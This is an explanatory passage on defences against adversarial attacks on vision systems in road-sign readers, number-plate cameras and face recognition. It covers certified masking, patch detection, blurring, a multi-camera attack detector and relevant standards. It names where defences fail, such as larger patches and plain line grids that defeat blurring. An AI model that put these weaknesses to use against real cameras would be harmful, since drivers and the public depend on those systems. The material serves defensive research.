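A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the output. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) is a certified defence against adversarial patches. It covers part of the image with a blank mask, runs the model, moves the mask and runs the model again. If the mask is large enough and its positions are close enough together, at least one position hides the whole patch, wherever it is.

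Suppose a picture of a stop sign is 12 columns wide and a patch can be at most one column wide. Four masks, each three columns wide, together cover every position. If the attacker puts a patch in column 2, only the first mask hides it.

| First mask | Answer | Answers with a second mask | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (columns 1–3) | Stop | Stop with B, C or D | Accept |
| B (columns 4–6) | Yield | Stop with A, yield with C or D | Reject |
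| C (columns 7–9) | Speed limit | Not needed | Majority answer |
| D (columns 10–12) | Speed limit | Not needed | Majority answer |

If all four answers had agreed, the software would have accepted their shared answer. Because they disagree, it tests each minority answer by adding a second mask. It accepts "stop", which stays the same under every second mask, and rejects "yield", which changes when mask A hides the patch. If every minority answer had failed this test, the software would have kept the majority answer.

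The proof's only condition is that the model classifies the unpatched image correctly under every pair of masks. The mask that hides the patch then gives the right answer in the first round, so the masks can't all agree on a wrong one. If the right answer is in the minority, it passes the second round, while a wrong minority answer fails because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right answer. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

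With 36 masks, 62.1% of ImageNet test images were certified against a square patch covering 2% of the image. Ordinary accuracy was 83.9%, less than one percentage point below the undefended model's. Certified accuracy fell to 46.1% for a patch covering about 8% of the image and to 20.5% for one covering a quarter. The proof holds only if the masks are large enough for the real patch, so it depends on the defender's estimate of the patch's size.

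Patch size is a problem for road signs. In a picture cropped to a 36-inch stop sign, REAP's small patch would cover about 8% of the area, and its two large patches together would cover about 31%. But sign recognition has fewer categories than ImageNet, which should make it easier to certify. On a ten-category subset of ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues certified 96.4% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image.

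The main version took 672 milliseconds per image, during which a car at 30 mph travels about nine metres. A faster version took 79 milliseconds but certified only 44.3% of images. Xiang and colleagues suggest checking only some frames of a video, or running the masks in parallel on several processors.

An enforcement camera can process its photographs hours later, so speed matters less. But number plates rarely meet the condition for the proof, because the model can't recover a character that a mask hides, whereas a stop sign is still recognisable with a piece missing.

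### Finding patches and limiting their influence

Other defences try to find the patch and remove it before the detector processes the image. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares 11 patch defences on 11 detectors, using 94,000 images with 94 types of patch. Adaptive attacks could "substantially bypass" the existing defences. Defences with complex or random models resisted these attacks relatively well, as did those based on properties that all patches share.

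In the same comparison, the detector's precision on the attacked objects was a better guide to a defence's value than how accurately the defence located patches. For example, a defence might find a patch on a pedestrian but erase so much of the picture that the detector still misses the person.

Some defences only raise an alarm when they detect a patch. Xiang and colleagues tested one called Minority Reports, which also uses masks, and certified up to 74.3% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image. This is higher than PatchCleanser's figure because detecting a patch is easier than recovering the right answer. However, an attacker can make Minority Reports raise an alarm every time. An agency running enforcement cameras could send those photographs to a reviewer, but a self-driving car can't wait for a review.

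A patch can also work by producing very large values inside the network, which outweigh the evidence from the rest of the image. Clipped BagNet, another defence in Xiang and colleagues' comparison, examines small regions of the image and limits these values. If a patch touches 9 of 100 regions and each region can add at most 1 point to an answer, the patch can add at most 9 points to a wrong answer, however extreme its pattern.

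Clipped BagNet needed only 12 milliseconds per image, but classifying from small regions made it much less accurate. On ImageNet, it classified 49.5% of unaltered images correctly and certified 7.1% against a patch covering 2% of the image. The certified figure also holds for adaptive attacks that use one patch of that size.

A newer method strengthens some of a network's internal values and weakens others. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that the method raised a small network's accuracy under attack by 4.99 percentage points, with a modest loss of accuracy on unaltered images. The main tests used small changes to whole images, so it isn't clear whether the method would help against a patch.

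### Defences for face recognition

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev et al., 2025) describes a contest held as part of IJCB, a biometrics conference. The organisers digitally altered good-quality face photographs, using ArcFace as a surrogate model, and tested the entrants' systems on them.

The winning system used an older model, FaceNet, and blurred each photograph before analysing it. Its equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common) was 4.11% on unaltered faces. The only entry with adversarial training came last, with an equal error rate of 39.24% even on unaltered faces. That entry was so inaccurate that it isn't much evidence against adversarial training in general. Tremoço and colleagues point out that success depends on the details of the training.

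Blurring worked well against perturbations made of fine detail. One gradient-based method succeeded in only 14% of dodging attempts against the winning defence. But a plain grid of black lines, which takes no computation to design, succeeded in 71.09% of attempts, and crudely corrupted pixel values succeeded in 81.75%. A pattern designed for the street must already work despite blur from distance and movement, so blurring the image again is unlikely to stop it.

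In another part of the contest, entrants had to detect altered photographs. The best entry overall missed 0.19% of them and wrongly flagged 3.47% of the unaltered ones. A street camera with the same false-alarm rate would flag about 3,470 of every 100,000 innocent passers-by. The organisers computed their perturbations without reference to the entrants' defences, so the contest didn't include adaptive attacks.

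Liveness checks look for signs that the camera is viewing a living face and not a photograph, a screen or a mask. They help keep impersonators out at an unattended door, although coloured light and reflections have defeated some of them. They don't help a watchlist camera recognise a wanted person wearing makeup computed to evade recognition, because the camera is still viewing a living face.

### Comparing a car's cameras

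*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks on a car's cameras in the CARLA simulator. One attack used sound waves to disturb a camera's stabiliser and blur the picture. Another used electromagnetic interference to add coloured strips, and a third made faint digital changes to the picture to create false objects.

CARLA's driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for crashes and traffic offences. On a 1,130-metre route, blurring every frame cut the driving agent Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.13, and blurring about two frames a second cut it to 36. Results for the other attacks were erratic, and stronger interference sometimes did less harm, so a single route is too little evidence to rank them.

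Sahu and colleagues' detector, AD², compares three overlapping camera views at two successive moments. It correctly labelled all 4,450 test samples as normal or as one of the three attacks, taking 0.16 milliseconds per sample. However, they had trained it on examples of the same three attacks and did not test it against attackers who knew about it. They argue that an attack designed to evade the detector would require very precise sound or electromagnetic signals.

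A sticker on a road sign might not trigger a detector that looks for inconsistencies between overlapping cameras or successive frames. Every camera would show the sticker in the same place, and it would still be there in the next frame.

The car also needs a safe response to an alarm, which Sahu and colleagues leave to future work. If it stopped at every alarm, an attacker could halt it by deliberately triggering the detector. Another agent, Interfuser, has a safety controller that restricts the car's actions, and the attacks generally affected it less. But even without an attack, Interfuser drove so cautiously that it ran out of time after 74% of the route.

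### Protection from ordinary engineering

Several of the most useful safeguards for cameras came from outside perturbation research. Designers combine exposures and sensors to deal with glare, darkness and equipment faults. They also use tracking to fill gaps when a passing lorry hides a sign. Enforcement agencies check that a plate matches the vehicle, which helps catch misread and false numbers.

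A second, shorter exposure could recover some plates that glare has erased. In the earlier example, glare of 235 turned the whole plate white. Half the exposure would put the background at about 208 and the characters at about 128, leaving plenty of contrast. This wouldn't require identifying whether the glare came from the sun or from a spray.

| Measure | Origin | Helps against | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
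| Training on faint changes | Perturbation research | Small changes to the image data | Stickers and glare |
| Training on patches | Perturbation research | Small patches on signs | Large patches on some detectors |
| Masking with a proof | Perturbation research | A patch up to a stated size | Larger patches, number plates |
| Several exposures | Ordinary engineering | Glare | Covered characters |
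| Colour and infrared pictures | Ordinary engineering | Ghost plates | Poor light for the colour picture |
| Memory across frames | Ordinary engineering | Hiding a sign briefly | Can prolong a false sign |
| Different kinds of sensor | Ordinary engineering | Hidden obstacles | The words or number on a sign |
| Comparing plate and vehicle | Enforcement practice | A random false number | Plates cloned from similar cars |

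The ordinary measures don't depend on how the attacker made the pattern, so some of them also work against mud and broken equipment. An operator can justify their cost even if nobody uses a computed pattern. But they were designed for accidental faults, and an attacker can look for cases where they fail or make the error worse. Perturbation research helps to find those cases, such as when a car keeps a false sign in its memory.

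### What standards ask for

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing whether a biometric system can detect fakes, uses two error rates: the share of attacks accepted as genuine and the share of genuine attempts rejected as attacks. Tremoço and colleagues used both in their contest, which shows that testers can apply them to adversarial examples. But they say that FATE, NIST's large programme for testing face-recognition products, does not explicitly address adversarial machine learning, although it does test the detection of fakes.

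For vehicles, UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to have a system for managing cybersecurity risks, and ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to manage those risks during engineering. Neither sets a minimum accuracy for reading a sign with an adversarial patch on it. NIST publishes a widely used classification of attacks on AI and their mitigations, which gives manufacturers and testers common terms but doesn't set a required level of performance.

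Manufacturers have little reason to reveal their defences, so it's hard to tell which laboratory methods they use. Tests on products don't settle this either. A newer Mobileye camera resisted McAfee's strip of tape, but it might have had a special defence or been better at reading numbers.

### A shortage of defence papers or of working products?

Zhang argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (May 2026) that the field rewards people more for breaking systems than for protecting them. Zhang examined 16 reviews of AI security and found that they cited 644 different attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio averaged 2.15 to 1 in 15 other surveys where Zhang could calculate it. It was higher at computer-vision conferences, reaching 4.64 to 1 at CVPR, one of the main ones.

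Zhang thinks unequal standards of proof are part of the reason. An attack paper can succeed by fooling one version of one model under favourable conditions. A defence has to work across many models and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the system much slower or less accurate. Other researchers may also break it soon after publication.

The counts are weak evidence of how much research exists, because they depend on which reviews Zhang chose. A review of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while a review of certified defences cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Zhang acknowledges that citations in reviews may not reflect the field's total output.

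Zhang also discusses the opposing view that the main shortage is of defences in working products. On this view, companies may have plenty of published ideas but lack the time, computing power or hardware to use them, and more papers wouldn't fix that. Zhang accepts that this may be true in some areas, but replies that other people can't check or build on solutions that companies keep private. He wants more support for both deployment and public research.

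For street cameras, the evidence suggests that deployment is the larger problem. Wu and colleagues showed the value of training on patches in 2019, and Hingun and colleagues tested a similar idea on thousands of real signs in 2022. But there is no public test of such a defence inside a production car or a commercial plate reader. That test would also provide the kind of open evidence that Zhang wants.

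### Which parts transfer

Threat models transfer most easily, because an operator who writes one has to state what an attacker can change and what the attacker knows. Someone attacking a speed camera can usually change only the area in and around one plate and has no access to the software. The operator can then rule out defences that only address changes to image files and give priority to readable photographs.

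Test methods transfer almost as well. A city buying a plate reader could test it with plain plates, frames with random patterns, and frames with patterns computed to fool the reader, all at the same distances and under the same lighting. The testers should know how the product's defences work and have time to adapt to them. They should also check whether each failure affects the fine that is issued.

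Defence algorithms need more work before they transfer to deployed systems. Training on adversarial patches is the most promising defence for road signs, but its success there doesn't show that it would work for faces or number plates. A manufacturer would have to retrain its own model on realistic attacks and measure how this affects the model's accuracy on ordinary images.

Provable guarantees transfer least to deployed systems, because they hold only for attacks within a stated limit. PatchCleanser's proof covers every pattern printed on a patch up to a set size, but an attacker can use a bigger patch.
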